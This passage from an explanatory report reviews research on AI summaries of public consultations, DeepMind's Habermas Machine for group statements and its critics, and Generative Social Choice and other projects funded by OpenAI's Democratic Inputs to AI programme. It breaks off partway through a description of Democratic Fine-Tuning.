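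To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 more opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether their view differed from that of most Americans. Summaries represented the people who answered yes less well. The gap was up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 for tariffs, and about 0.02 for how AI changes people's lives. A gap of 0.08 equals about two-thirds of a point on the five-point scale that human raters used. When the researchers instead used software to pick out unusual comments, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. Random groups of the same size differed by at most 0.002, so group size can't explain the results.

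The two methods mostly identified different people. Some participants who felt they were in a minority had written fairly ordinary comments, such as that they weren't sure what tariffs would do. Other participants had unusual ideas without realising it. Asking participants whether they hold a minority view will therefore miss many of the comments that a summary is likely to drop.

The small model's scores agreed only moderately with human ratings, with a correlation of about 0.48, so the averages deserve more trust than the score for any single opinion. The best general-purpose language model reached only about 0.20, which is a reason for caution about using one chatbot to mark another's summaries. The researchers also found that quality rose as the number of opinions grew from 10 to about 100 and then levelled off, which they take to mean that models don't cope well with large consultations.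 But they scored each summary against all the opinions that went into it, so a summary of 300 opinions represented them about as well as a summary of 100 did, which seems acceptable.

A summary also depends heavily on which model writes it. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four language models 1,260 public comments on an American rule about the food that shops must stock to accept food assistance benefits. On 150 comments that the researchers had labelled, the models identified whether a comment supported or opposed the rule with 93% to 96% accuracy. The models agreed far less about what the comments argued. All four assigned the same theme to only 1.4% of comments, and they assigned three or four different themes to 78%.

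For example, a convenience store worker objected that requiring a minimum stock of every product would lead to spoiled food, and pointed out that many customers don't use the benefits. One model labelled the comment "inventory waste", another labelled it "small store burden", and the other two labelled it as an impact on small businesses. These labels are all reasonable, but an official who read only the first model's report might try to fix the rule for perishable goods, while an official who read one of the others might consider an exemption for small shops.

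Rewording the instructions changed the theme labels, but less than switching models did. Najera and colleagues tried five versions of the same instructions. On average, only 13% of theme labels matched when the same model was given two versions, and 3% matched between two different models. Some of the mismatches are only differences in wording, since "food access" and "access to food" count as different labels.

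Najera and colleagues also ran the same instructions ten times per model with a list of 17 categories that experts had drawn up. Each model's accuracy on themes varied by about three percentage points or less between runs, though a steady average can hide changes in how individual comments were categorised. Accuracy ranged from 41% for the worst model to 70% for the best. The list raised full agreement among the models to 30%, but the researchers argue that it did so partly by suppressing differences, because a comment that made two arguments still had to go in one category.

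These tests don't cover whether a summary preserves the reasoning that connects one claim to another. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) proposes a way to measure this. The method maps which arguments support or undermine each proposal in a debate, does the same for the summary, and compares the two. The researchers applied it to European Parliament debates as a proof of concept.

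### Checking a summary

In *Democracy's Compression Problem* (Reboot Democracy, August 2026), Beth Simone Noveck argues that governments should hold AI summaries of public input to a higher standard. She says readers should be able to trace each point to its source, summaries should preserve disagreement, and people should be able to contest how a summary represents them. There is less evidence for such safeguards than for the problems.

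Linking claims to quotations is the most common safeguard. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes VoicesView, a tool that summarises comments from city council meetings. Each claim in its summary has a citation that opens the meeting recording at the moment the person spoke. Readers who click on the citations can easily catch an invented or distorted claim, but they can't see what the summary leaves out. VoicesView summarises ten comments on an issue, chosen from a collection of hundreds, and ignores comments shorter than 200 characters. When a blockchain foundation tried Talk to the City on its members' views, the quotations were often too short to show the reasoning behind a claim.

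Human review does catch errors. After the Michigan participants flagged 26 claims, the organisers corrected 11 and removed 15. But each participant had only 44 claims to check on average, and a personal interest in getting them right. A civil servant reviewing a summary of 10,000 strangers' comments has far more to check and no such interest.

Models can also sway reviewers. Najera and colleagues had one person label 40 comments, then showed that person the models' labels. The reviewer changed 21 of the 40 labels, 12 to an idea the models had already suggested and nine to a new one. The reviewer considered some of the changes improvements. In one case, a model's quotation showed the reviewer that a label had been too narrow. Since only one person took part, the study can't show how often reviewers defer to the models. Organisers can reduce the risk by having people read a sample of comments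 before they see any summary.

The right to contest a summary has hardly been tested outside the Michigan project. Devine and colleagues recommend returning summaries to participants to check their accuracy, but they don't report any resulting corrections. In a large consultation, organisers could send each participant the claims attributed to them and ask whether the claims are right and what is missing. The second question matters more, because readers can't detect omissions from quotations.

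Najera and colleagues propose running several models and having people read the comments on which the models disagree. How much reading this saves depends on the models' instructions. With open-ended instructions, the models disagreed seriously about 85% of the comments, so staff would save little reading. With the experts' list, they disagreed seriously about 266 of the 1,260 comments, or 21%. Staff could manage that much reading, although the models can also agree on a bad label.

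An easier way to check for omissions would be to draw 100 comments at random and have people look for each one's main point in the finished report. If ten were missing, the share missing from the full set of comments would probably lie between 5% and 18%. Organisers could publish that estimate with the summary and read the missing comments to see whether they came mostly from one kind of person.

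## How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement, and what the experiments found

The Habermas Machine, a research system from Google DeepMind, drafts a statement on behalf of a small group, collects the members' criticisms and drafts again. In an ordinary consultation, people who comment rarely see the summary of what they said, and few get a chance to correct it. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues reported tests of the system on several thousand British residents in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, 2024).

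The Habermas Machine is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Its developers say he proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. Critics of the system say he held no such view.

### One round of mediation

A group of about five people deals with one question, such as whether to lower the voting age, in roughly 15 minutes:

1. Each participant has five minutes to write an opinion in private. The average opinion is 65 words long.
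2. The system reads the opinions and returns several group statements.
3. Participants rate how far they agree with each statement and how well it argues its case. They also rank the statements, and software combines the rankings to find a winner.
4. Each participant writes a private critique of the winner.
5. The system drafts new statements from the opinions, the first winner and the critiques, and participants rate and rank these too.
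6. Each participant chooses between the first winner and the winning revision.

Participants never talk to each other or read each other's opinions. Some human mediators work this way, meeting each side privately before proposing terms that both might accept. These private meetings are called caucuses, so Tessler and colleagues call their system a caucus mediator. The researchers told participants that an algorithm wrote the statements.

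A session covered three questions and took about an hour. Before and after the session, participants rated their agreement with a short position on each question, such as "Taxes are too high", on a seven-point scale. The ratings measured changes in people's views on the issue, separately from whether they liked the group statement.

### The election inside the machine

Steps 2 and 5 use two language models. The first, a version of DeepMind's 2022 model Chinchilla, writes 16 candidate statements. It was trained further on group statements that earlier participants had rated highly. About 2,500 people supplied the training data.

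The second is a smaller reward model. It reads one person's opinion and one candidate statement and gives a score for how much that person would agree. The researchers trained it on pairs of statements that people had ranked, using a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model:

probability of preferring A to B = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

If A scores one point higher than B for a given person, the formula gives a 73% chance that the person prefers A. The scores produce a predicted ranking of all 16 candidates for each group member.

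A social choice function, a rule that turns individual rankings into one collective choice, then picks the winner. The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which compares candidates two at a time. Suppose five people discuss whether chatbots should give medical advice, and the model has drafted three statements:

- A: Chatbots may give medical advice if they add a warning.
- B: Chatbots may explain symptoms and treatments but must leave diagnosis to a doctor.
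- C: Chatbots should refuse medical questions.

| People | Predicted ranking |
|---|---|
| Two | A, B, C |
| Two | C, B, A |
| One | B, A, C |

Only one person puts B first, while A and C have two first choices each. But three of the five people prefer B to A, and three prefer B to C, so B wins both contests and the Schulze method selects it. The form of ranked-choice voting common in American elections would eliminate B first, because it has the fewest first choices, and A would then beat C 3 to 2. The Schulze method is better at finding a compromise that most people can accept, even if few love it.

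Sometimes no candidate wins all its contests, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. With three candidates, the Schulze method then disregards the narrowest of those wins. It also keeps near-duplicates from splitting the vote, which matters when one model writes all the candidates. Suppose three people want a compromise, two want a one-sided statement, and the model has drafted the compromise in three almost identical versions. If only first choices counted, each version might get one vote and lose to the one-sided statement.

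An earlier DeepMind system, from 2022, used predicted strengths of preference. One version maximised the group's total satisfaction, and another maximised that of its least satisfied member. In their 2026 paper on Fishkin's trilemma, Tessler and colleagues explain that such a system relies on the assumption that one person's strong dislike can be weighed against another's mild approval, and that it rewards people who exaggerate. Rankings count everyone's preferences equally, however strongly they express them.

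The system runs the simulated election once for every statement that participants see. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) reports that participants rank four statements, so the system writes 64 candidates in total. Participants can overrule the predictions when they vote, but only by choosing among the four statements that won the simulated elections.

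Errors could therefore affect some people more than others. Tessler and colleagues warned in 2026 that the reward model may misjudge people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. They suggest showing participants the predictions so that they can correct them. Apart from a rule against exact repeats, nothing makes the model that writes the candidate statements cover the range of opinion. If no candidate includes a group's view, a fair election can't help that group.

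When the researchers removed parts of the system to see which mattered, they found that the simulated election contributed most to producing statements that people endorsed. Their small reward model also outperformed Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger general-purpose model given instructions but no special training. Developers have released far stronger models since, so this comparison may no longer hold.

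### The contest with human mediators

Tessler and colleagues ran seven experiments, three of which repeated the full procedure with different groups. They registered their sample sizes and main analyses in advance, so they couldn't choose the most favorable analysis afterwards.

| Experiment | People | Design |
|---|---|---|
| Human mediators | 439 | Groups compare a machine's statement with a person's |
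| Main cohorts 1 to 3 | 1,692 | Full procedure, with critiques and revision |
| Critique exclusion | 245 | Groups compare revisions that used their critiques with revisions that ignored them |
| Opinion exposure | 372 | People read and rate each other's opinions, with no group statement |
| Virtual citizens' assembly | 200 | Full procedure with a representative sample |

In the experiment with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. Mediators received training and earned a bonus for each statement that the group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. They also agreed with the machine's statements more strongly and rated them higher for quality.

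The machine's statements averaged 126 words, compared with 105 for the mediators' statements, and people tended to favour longer statements. But participants still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

The mediators were ordinary participants, so the result shows that the machine writes somewhat better group statements than a briefly trained amateur, but not how it would compare with a professional. This experiment also had no critique round, and a skilled mediator might be strongest at answering objections.

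The researchers then asked 155 outsiders to rate the statements on nine qualities. The outsiders found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and more logical, better at capturing the majority's view, and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. The ratings showed no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions, whether they included the minority's view, or how polarising they were.

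The publicity for the article goes further. Its opening summary says outside judges rated the machine's statements higher for "perceived fairness", and the abstract that Tessler and colleagues published on DeepMind's website calls them more "unbiased". The closest support for either claim is the finding that human mediators seemed more likely to write in their own opinions. Leaving out one's own opinions is one kind of fairness, but a reader of the summary would expect the judges to have found the machine's statements a fairer account of what people said, and they didn't. The evidence for some of the other differences is also weak. A strict correction for testing nine qualities would require a p-value below about 0.006, and only the result on clarity and informativeness (0.001) meets it.

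Critiques improved the statements. In the three main cohorts, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. The critique exclusion experiment tested whether this was only because they had put more work into it by then. People wrote critiques and then ranked several revisions, some of which used their critiques and some of which didn't. They preferred the ones that did. Organisers of consultations on AI could include a critique step without using the machine.

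### Whether groups came closer together

Tessler and colleagues measured division by subtracting the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's. A 3 to 2 split scores 20 points, a 4 to 1 split 60 and a unanimous group 100. Scores rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points in the three main cohorts, or about 8 on average.

When a group is split 3 to 2, one person changing sides adds 40 points, so an average rise of 8 points equals one person changing sides in every fifth discussion of a question. The share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6% in the first cohort, with similar rises in the other two. A group counted as unanimous as long as everyone was on the same side, so one member moving from "somewhat disagree" to "somewhat agree" could be enough.

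The opinion exposure experiment tested whether learning what others thought was enough to bring people together. Participants read and rated each other's opinions but saw no group statement, and their agreement scores fell by 0.5 points, well within chance. This is good evidence that something in the mediated procedure brings people together, but it doesn't identify what, because the comparison group also wrote no critiques and never voted on a shared text.

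The convergence may not depend on AI. When a group preferred a human mediator's statement to the machine's, its members converged by a similar amount. Tessler and colleagues had not planned this analysis, but it suggests that the private caucus and the shared text produce the convergence, whoever writes the text. The machine's advantage would then be that it is cheaper and faster than a human mediator.

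The researchers measured opinions immediately after the session. Nobody has reported whether people who used the Habermas Machine still held their new views a month later.

### Majorities, minorities and drift

A group statement can win approval by leaving out the minority's views. To check for this, the researchers used software that converts a text into 768 numbers representing its meaning. For each question, they converted a plain "yes" answer and a plain "no" answer, drew a line between them and measured where each opinion and each group statement fell on it. The positions correlated fairly well (0.64) with people's own ratings. Of the group statements, 96% fell between the most extreme opinions in their group.

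The researchers then calculated what mixture of majority and minority opinions best reproduced each statement's position. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. That is a small shift towards the minority, from 0.42 to 0.28 on a scale where the majority stands at +1 and the minority at −1. Presumably the people least satisfied with the first statement wrote the critiques that changed it most.

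Participants' opinions drifted towards the majority instead. The majority gained members in 29% to 32% of rounds, compared with 20% to 26% for the minority. Random changes of mind would favour the minority, since a majority has more members to lose, so the drift is probably not random.

This looks like the conformity that Sunstein found in jury-like groups, which caucus mediation was supposed to reduce. Tessler and colleagues reply that the minority gained weight in many rounds, so the statements didn't simply favour the majority. They also found no link between the number of majority-leaning statements a group saw and how far its members moved towards the majority. That missing link is weak evidence, but the minority's extra weight in the revised statements is stronger. People may have moved because the majority's arguments were better, or because they could tell from a text beginning "We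 believe" what most of the group thought, even with nobody else in the room. The experiments can't separate these explanations.

### The 200-person assembly

Most participants came from an online platform. For a stricter test, the Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that runs lotteries for citizens' assemblies, recruited 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They used the machine online in three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023. Every group discussed the same nine questions, so the researchers could see whether separate groups moved in the same direction.

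They found some movement on five of the nine:

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

Opinions on Brexit did not change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but the change in ratings was not statistically significant.

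Tessler and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory and call the evidence for the last three rows of the table marginal. Chance alone probably doesn't explain all five results, since nine tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce one false positive at most about half the time. The assembly also had no comparison group that answered the same questions without the machine, which is a more serious problem.

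If the model had a political leaning, separate groups would also move in the same direction, because they would all be reading the same writer's statements. The researchers checked whether groups moved further towards agreement when the machine's statements leaned that way. Their estimate was 0.11 with a standard error of 0.07, which is compatible with either no effect or a modest one. The test therefore supports only the claim that they found no sign of AI bias causing the shifts, which is weaker than the claim in the article's summary that it did not cause them.

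This matters especially for AI rules. A company that used its own model to mediate a discussion of its own regulation would need to show much more than this. Palomo Hernández thinks Google gains from demonstrating a socially useful AI, because people who see less risk in the technology will demand less regulation. Most of the article's authors worked at DeepMind, and they declared no competing interests. Preregistration and the public release of their data are partial safeguards.

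### What endorsing a statement means

After 60.3% of rounds, participants said their view had not changed, and after 30.1% they said it had moved closer to the group's. Yet in two-thirds of rounds they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion as the better expression of their current view. For many people, the machine seems to have put their existing view into better words than they had managed in five minutes.

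In that case, endorsement partly measures how well a statement is written. A vague statement could also win endorsement by leaving out whatever the group disagreed about. Tessler and colleagues answer that they aimed for "common ground", a term from linguistics for what people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing it. In their 2026 paper they add that such a statement might record both a point the group agrees on and one it disagrees on, which would give a later meeting its agenda.

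This is a reasonable defence of a modest claim. It also limits what organisers can do with a statement, because people who accept a statement as a starting point, like people who click "agree" on Polis, haven't accepted the trade-offs it involves. Participants' position ratings are better evidence of what they want, and these ratings changed much less than the enthusiasm for the statements might suggest.

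### Strangers, experts and facts

In *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM), Henrik Skaug Sætra objects to calling the procedure deliberation. He compares it to putting people in isolated pods where they speak only to a machine. He thinks friction between people is the most important part of the democratic process, because an opponent's anger or hesitation reveals what they value. He points out that the researchers didn't measure whether participants came to trust or respect one another, so the machine might have found wording that hid an unresolved conflict. He also fears that people will read a text less critically if they think a machine must be neutral.

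Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people who never meet can't build relationships, and that a policy may fail if its supporters don't trust each other. They also see advantages in privacy, since nobody has to fear a stranger's reaction or compete with the loudest person. In their surveys, participants usually felt they had influenced the outcome, almost never felt unwanted pressure and often said they had learned about other viewpoints. These answers address part of Sætra's complaint. But someone can understand a viewpoint from a paragraph of merged text without respecting the person who holds it, and the surveys included no questions about respect.

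The two sides could compromise by using the machine while people still talk to each other. In 2026 Tessler and colleagues suggested that a human facilitator could use it to prepare a draft, edit the draft and bring it to the group's discussion. They also cite a study by Gelauff and others in which participants in online Deliberative Polls rated small video discussions with an automated moderator about as highly as those with a human one. That software manages the conversation but doesn't write a text for the group. Nobody seems to have tested the machine's drafts together with live conversation.

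The lack of expert evidence is a more serious gap for rules on AI. A citizens' assembly normally hears from specialists before it deliberates, but the DeepMind assembly skipped that step. The machine doesn't check facts or keep people on topic, and Tessler and colleagues warn that ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement. Most people have some experience of taxes and childcare, but far fewer know what safety testing of a chatbot involves. Five people who don't know could easily endorse a clear, well-argued statement demanding a test that doesn't exist.

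The researchers reply that the machine should be one part of a larger process, with balanced recruitment and expert testimony supplied by other means. Their 2026 paper also proposes AI assistants that answer participants' questions from a vetted set of documents, and a way for participants to attach notes to one another's claims. The paper acknowledges that an assistant that talks to each person alone would have many opportunities to steer them. None of these additions was part of the 2024 experiments, so the results apply only to a process that draws on what participants already know.

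### From five people to a thousand

All the tests used groups of about five. Tessler and colleagues say that people can compete with the machine at that size, and that its real advantage should appear with hundreds of opinions, which a human mediator couldn't merge. A modern language model can read a thousand opinions at once, but nobody has shown that it can turn them into a good group statement.

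The 2026 paper identifies two risks. A system that seeks approval from a very large group might produce short, bland statements, like those sometimes found in Polis's consensus lists. A statement based on a thousand opinions would also be hard to check, so an invented view might go unnoticed.

It proposes merging the groups in tiers. With 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten, for example, the machine would find a statement for each table, then look for a statement that each cluster of ten tables could share, and finally merge the ten cluster statements into one. Residents could check the result at every level by reading the ten opinions from their own table, the ten table statements from their cluster, and the ten cluster statements behind the final text. Each resident would read 30 short texts instead of 1,000.

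Tiers can let a minority decide the outcome, as can happen in elections by district. If each tier adopted whatever six out of ten wanted, six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters would be enough. That is 216 people, or about 22% of the total. The machine writes compromises and doesn't count majorities in this way, and random seating would make such a pattern very unlikely. Seating people by neighbourhood or profession would make it more likely.

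Merging could also lose rare views. If 30 of the 1,000 residents share an unusual concern, most of them will be the only person at their table who has it. The concern then goes through three rounds of merging, each starting from a text that already gives it less weight. In the five-person experiments, critiques increased the minority's weight, so a critique round at every tier might protect such views, though it would take more of everybody's time.

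The machine doesn't reduce the time participants must spend. If 1,000 people each spend 15 minutes on a question, together they spend 250 hours. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a system meant to save this time by having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf.

### Whether agreement is the right aim

Some critics would object even if the machine worked perfectly. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), argues that its designers misread Habermas. He says Habermas thinks people who argue in good faith must be open to agreement, because otherwise they are only trying to get their way. Whether they reach agreement is a separate matter, and in a 2022 article Habermas called consensus "unattainable". The Habermas Machine turns an attitude speakers should have into a result the procedure must produce. If a discussion showed that two positions were irreconcilable, that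 would count as a failure of the machine, though it might be an honest result.

Volpe's *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (2025) is more sympathetic. It accepts that AI can help deliberation but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces and whether that agreement is morally inclusive. According to Zaghouani's summary in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to work out their own positions through discussion.

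Tessler and colleagues anticipated this objection in 2024, writing that a group statement needn't express a single view and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a disagreement. The procedure allows such statements, and a participant could prompt one by objecting that a draft hides the group's disagreement. But the reward model favours statements people are likely to agree with, and the Schulze method always picks a winner, even when the whole group dislikes every candidate. The machine's output therefore can't show that it found no common ground. Organisers can show this by publishing the participants' ratings and deciding beforehand how much support a statement needs. They could also attach a dissenting statement, much as Beltoft and colleagues propose for contested parts of a constitution.

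Palomo Hernández also complains that participants had no control over the agenda. The researchers wrote 175 example questions, used a language model to generate 10,000 questions from them, and removed those that might provoke offensive comments, which left about 5,500. The examples included horoscopes and corporate taxes, and he suggests that regulating big technology companies would have been an obvious addition. He concedes that organisers could let participants choose the questions. The criticism therefore applies more to the experiments than to the tool, but it would apply in full to a technology company that chose the questions for a consultation on AI.

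His objection that the machine follows a utilitarian idea of fairness, adding up satisfaction across the group, is weaker because it rests on the 2022 system, and the 2024 version compares rankings instead. His deeper objection applies to both versions. He argues that the machine takes people's preferences as given and looks for a text that fits them, while deliberation should help people decide what to prefer.

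Some political scientists would replace consensus with meta-consensus, in which people understand how their reasons lead to their preferences, even if they still disagree about what to do. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, describes a way to measure it, the Deliberative Reason Index. Participants rate 20 to 40 statements about an issue and rank several policies. For every pair of participants, researchers calculate how similar their ratings are and how similar their rankings are, each as a correlation between −1 and 1. Then:

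index = 1 − 2 × (average gap between the two correlations)

If two people's reasons correlate at 0.6 but their policy rankings correlate at −0.2, the gap is 0.8 and their score is −0.6. They share most of their reasons but rank the policies differently, so at least one of them may not have thought the matter through. Two opponents whose reasons and rankings both correlate at −0.5 get a perfect score of 1, because they disagree about policy as much as they do about reasons.

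The index has tended to rise in successful deliberations among people. Measuring it in groups that use the Habermas Machine would show whether they understand their disagreements better or have only found wording they can all accept. Nobody seems to have done this. Flechtner's own experiments tested AI agents debating among themselves, so they don't answer the question.

A better group statement is of little use if no institution has to respond to it. *Public opinion alone won't save democracy* (2024), a commentary by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Rocío Titiunik, appeared in the same issue of *Science*. According to The New World, they argued that protecting democracy requires equal attention to "political institutions, electoral rules, and the behaviour of elites". Palomo Hernández makes the related point that the machine deals only with isolated individuals and leaves out the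 organisations that connect a small discussion to the wider public. Tessler and colleagues don't really dispute this. They say the machine's statements are proposals for people to amend, approve or reject, and they don't expect it to make binding policy.

### Rival designs

No independent team seems to have published a replication of the 2024 experiments, so the main findings come from one group of researchers and one country. Other researchers have proposed designs that address some of the objections.

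Generative Social Choice, which Fish and colleagues introduced in 2023, produces a set of statements instead of one. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* describes the method. To represent 100 people with five statements, a language model first writes a statement that some group of 20 people would strongly support. The method marks the 20 strongest supporters as satisfied, then repeats the process with the remaining people until it has five statements. A faction with a fifth of the participants can therefore expect a statement of its own without having to persuade the rest.

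This is useful when officials want to know the range of opinion, but it leaves them to reconcile statements that might contradict each other. The Habermas Machine attempts to do that for them. For AI rules, an organiser could sensibly use a set of statements to find out what positions people hold, and a group statement to test whether they can accept a particular compromise.

Zaghouani would keep the single statement but change what the system rewards. His formula adds points for covering every cluster of opinion and for representing minorities, and subtracts points for leaving out important critiques, so predicted endorsement alone would no longer decide the winner. Participants and facilitators would agree in advance on limits for each weight. Every statement would have to include at least one minority criticism and a line stating the remaining conflict.

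His design would also let participants trace each clause to the comments behind it. The software would remove a comment, write the clause again and check whether it changes. Comparing the wording can mislead, because two people may make the same point when only one of them influenced the text. Participants could make up to three challenges a round to clauses that misrepresented them, and people in small opinion groups would get more. These features would meet several of the critics' demands, but Zaghouani has published only a blueprint, with no results from participants. The extra rules might also make the statements longer and less popular, in which case organisers would have to decide how much endorsement to give up for a fuller record of dissent.

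## What the ten OpenAI-funded teams built and found

In May 2023, OpenAI announced ten $100,000 grants under its Democratic Inputs to AI programme. Generative Social Choice was one of the projects that won. OpenAI reported in January 2024 that it had received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries. A committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts in democratic governance chose the winning teams, which had members from 12 countries.

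Applications closed on 24 June, and the teams' public reports were due less than four months later, on 20 October. Teams either wrote their own questions or chose from eight about how AI systems should behave, such as whether assistants may give medical advice. OpenAI told applicants that it cared more about better methods than about the answers, so the policies the teams produced are mainly tests of their methods.

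The participant numbers in the table come from the teams' papers and a later paper on Generative Social Choice. A dash means OpenAI's list of projects gives no number, although the grant required at least 500 people.

| Project | Method | Participants | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case Law for AI Policy | Experts and lay people judge example cases | – | A collection of cases to guide later judgements |
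| Collective Dialogues | Online discussion; GPT-4 drafts clauses | 4,700 over three runs | Three sets of guidelines |
| Deliberation at Scale | Small video calls with an AI facilitator | – | A video discussion tool |
| Democratic Fine-Tuning | A chatbot interviews people about their values | 500 | A graph of 85 values |
| Aligned (Energize.AI) | Live mass voting that rewards agreement across divides | – | Guidelines for AI models |
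| Generative Social Choice | A language model condenses written opinions | Hundreds | A short list of statements |
| Inclusive.AI | Underserved groups spread voting tokens over proposals | – | A comparison of voting methods |
| Rappler | Linked online and in-person focus groups in the Philippines | – | A consultation process |
| Ubuntu-AI | African creatives contribute material about their work | – | A platform that pays contributors |
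| Recursive Public | Polis votes and AI summaries | 1,067 in three groups | A map of priorities for AI |

Some of the ten projects don't involve deliberation. Ubuntu-AI, for instance, pays people for training data, which may be fairer than taking it for free but doesn't involve them in weighing options. Generative Social Choice, Democratic Fine-Tuning and Collective Dialogues come closest to a full method for turning public views into rules.

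### Generative Social Choice: a short list with a guarantee

In *Generative Social Choice* (2023), Fish, Gölz and colleagues wanted to prove that a short list of statements represents participants fairly. With n people and k statements, each statement represents n/k people, so any group at least that large is entitled to a statement on the list if its members could all agree on one.

To put this in symbols, let uᵢ(α) be how well statement α captures person i's view. The organisers match each person i to one statement on the list, called ω(i), with n/k people per statement (rounded up or down). The list satisfies balanced justified representation if some such matching leaves no group S, statement α and level of satisfaction θ for which all three of these conditions hold:

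- |S| ≥ n/k, so the group is large enough to deserve a statement.
- uᵢ(α) ≥ θ for everyone in S, so α would satisfy them all.
- uᵢ(ω(i)) < θ for everyone in S, so none of them got a statement that good.

Here α can be any statement, including one that nobody has written yet, whereas Polis can select only from statements that people have submitted.

Suppose ten people discuss how far a chatbot should adapt to its user, and the list has five statements, so each statement represents two people. Six people want the chatbot to adapt both its tone and its opinions, three want it to adapt only its tone, and one wants no adaptation. Each person is satisfied only by a statement of their own view.

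| Statements on the list | People stuck with a view they reject | Fair? |
|---|---|---|
| Five for full adaptation | Three for tone only, one for none | No: the three could claim a statement |
| Three for full adaptation, one for tone only, one for none | One for tone only | Yes: one person is too few |
| One for full adaptation, two for tone only, two for none | Four for full adaptation | No: the four could claim two statements |

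The last list includes every view, so it would satisfy a rule that only required a suitable statement for each group. The equal matching rules it out because the list gives most of its space to the minority.

The guarantee can leave out larger groups as the number of participants grows. With 100 people and five statements, a list can satisfy the guarantee even if 19 people who share a view have no statement representing them.

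In the example, the software satisfies two people at a time and then sets them aside. It judges each candidate statement by the less satisfied of the two. As a result, if two people would both rate some statement "excellent", at least one of them gets a statement they rate that highly. When the software sets aside the first of them, the other is still available, so it could choose the statement they both like. It chooses a different one only if that satisfies both people in its pair at least as well, so the first person must get an "excellent" statement.

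This proof assumes a language model that always finds the best statement and predicts everyone's ratings exactly. Fish and colleagues tested the predictions with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Given a participant's written answers and four of their ratings, the model predicted a fifth with an average error of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. When two true ratings differed, it put them in the right order 86.7% of the time. Nobody can directly test whether the model finds the best statement, because that would require searching every possible statement.

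The first full pilot, on how far chatbots should adapt to their users, involved hundreds of people. A revised version of the paper reports a later pilot on abortion, from August 2024. The software condensed the views of 100 US residents into five statements: three in favour of abortion rights, one against, and one combining unease about abortion with support for legal access in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements. The researchers matched 20 people to each statement, and 84 of the 100 said that theirs captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

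The 84% is somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the matching that gave the highest average rating. They also had GPT-4o write five statements from everybody's answers in a single request, without any voting theory, and 78 people gave that list the same high ratings. The largest group with a shared complaint had five people for the team's list and nine for GPT-4o's, both well short of the 20 needed to violate the guarantee. The voting theory therefore improved the result only a little over a plain request to a good model.

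It also provides a standard that outsiders can check. Fish and colleagues suggest that in important cases participants vote on each other's statements as well as those on the list. If a large enough group prefers one of those participants' statements to what it was given, the organisers would reject the list.

A model can't read everything a million people write. Fish and colleagues prove that if it can read input from only an eighth of the participants at a time, no reasonably fast procedure can keep the guarantee for every possible pattern of opinion. But the patterns that break the guarantee are contrived, because for almost any set of people there must be a separate statement that only they like. If opinions have some structure, such as varying along a few dimensions, the model can read a random sample in each round. The sample doesn't have to grow with the population, but the size required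 by the proof rises with the fourth power of the number of statements, so doubling the number of statements multiplies the sample size by at least 16.

In *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) call the earlier system largely a proof of concept and address two of its weaknesses. Organisers had to fix the number of statements in advance and couldn't control their length. The new version gives the whole list a word limit, B, and a group can claim a statement of c words if it has at least c × n/B members, where n is the number of participants. With ten people and a limit of 100 words, each person's share is ten words. If nine people hold one view and the tenth holds the opposite, the nine get 90 words and the dissenter gets ten.

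The other weakness was the assumption that the model is perfect. Boehmer and colleagues prove that the guarantee weakens gradually as the model's errors grow. Their software, PROSE, beat four simpler methods on drug reviews and on a Polis discussion about improving a city. But these tests used existing texts, and the satisfaction scores seem to be a model's predictions, so the result needs confirming with people who can read the list and object.

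*Habermolt*, the 2026 paper on AI representatives, cites the guarantee as a theoretical foundation for this kind of work. However, its platform picks a single winning statement by the Schulze method, so a group with a fifth of the members is not guaranteed a statement.

### Democratic Fine-Tuning: the values behind the opinions

Democratic Fine-Tuning, by the Meaning Alignment Institute, asks people for the values behind their opinions. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) point out in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* that the American public's list of chatbot rules mixed items as different as "The AI should be fun" and a call to rectify historical injustices. Two people who agree with such a rule may mean different things by it.

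They use the philosopher Charles Taylor's definition of values as the criteria for choosing that matter to people for more than practical reasons. When someone picks a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend, whether it is open is only a practical criterion, but whether the two can talk intimately there is a value.

The method, which the researchers call Moral Graph Elicitation, has five steps:

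1. Each participant picks one of three difficult messages to a chatbot. One comes from a Christian girl considering an abortion, another from a parent whose ten-year-old won't do his homework, and another from somebody asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used.
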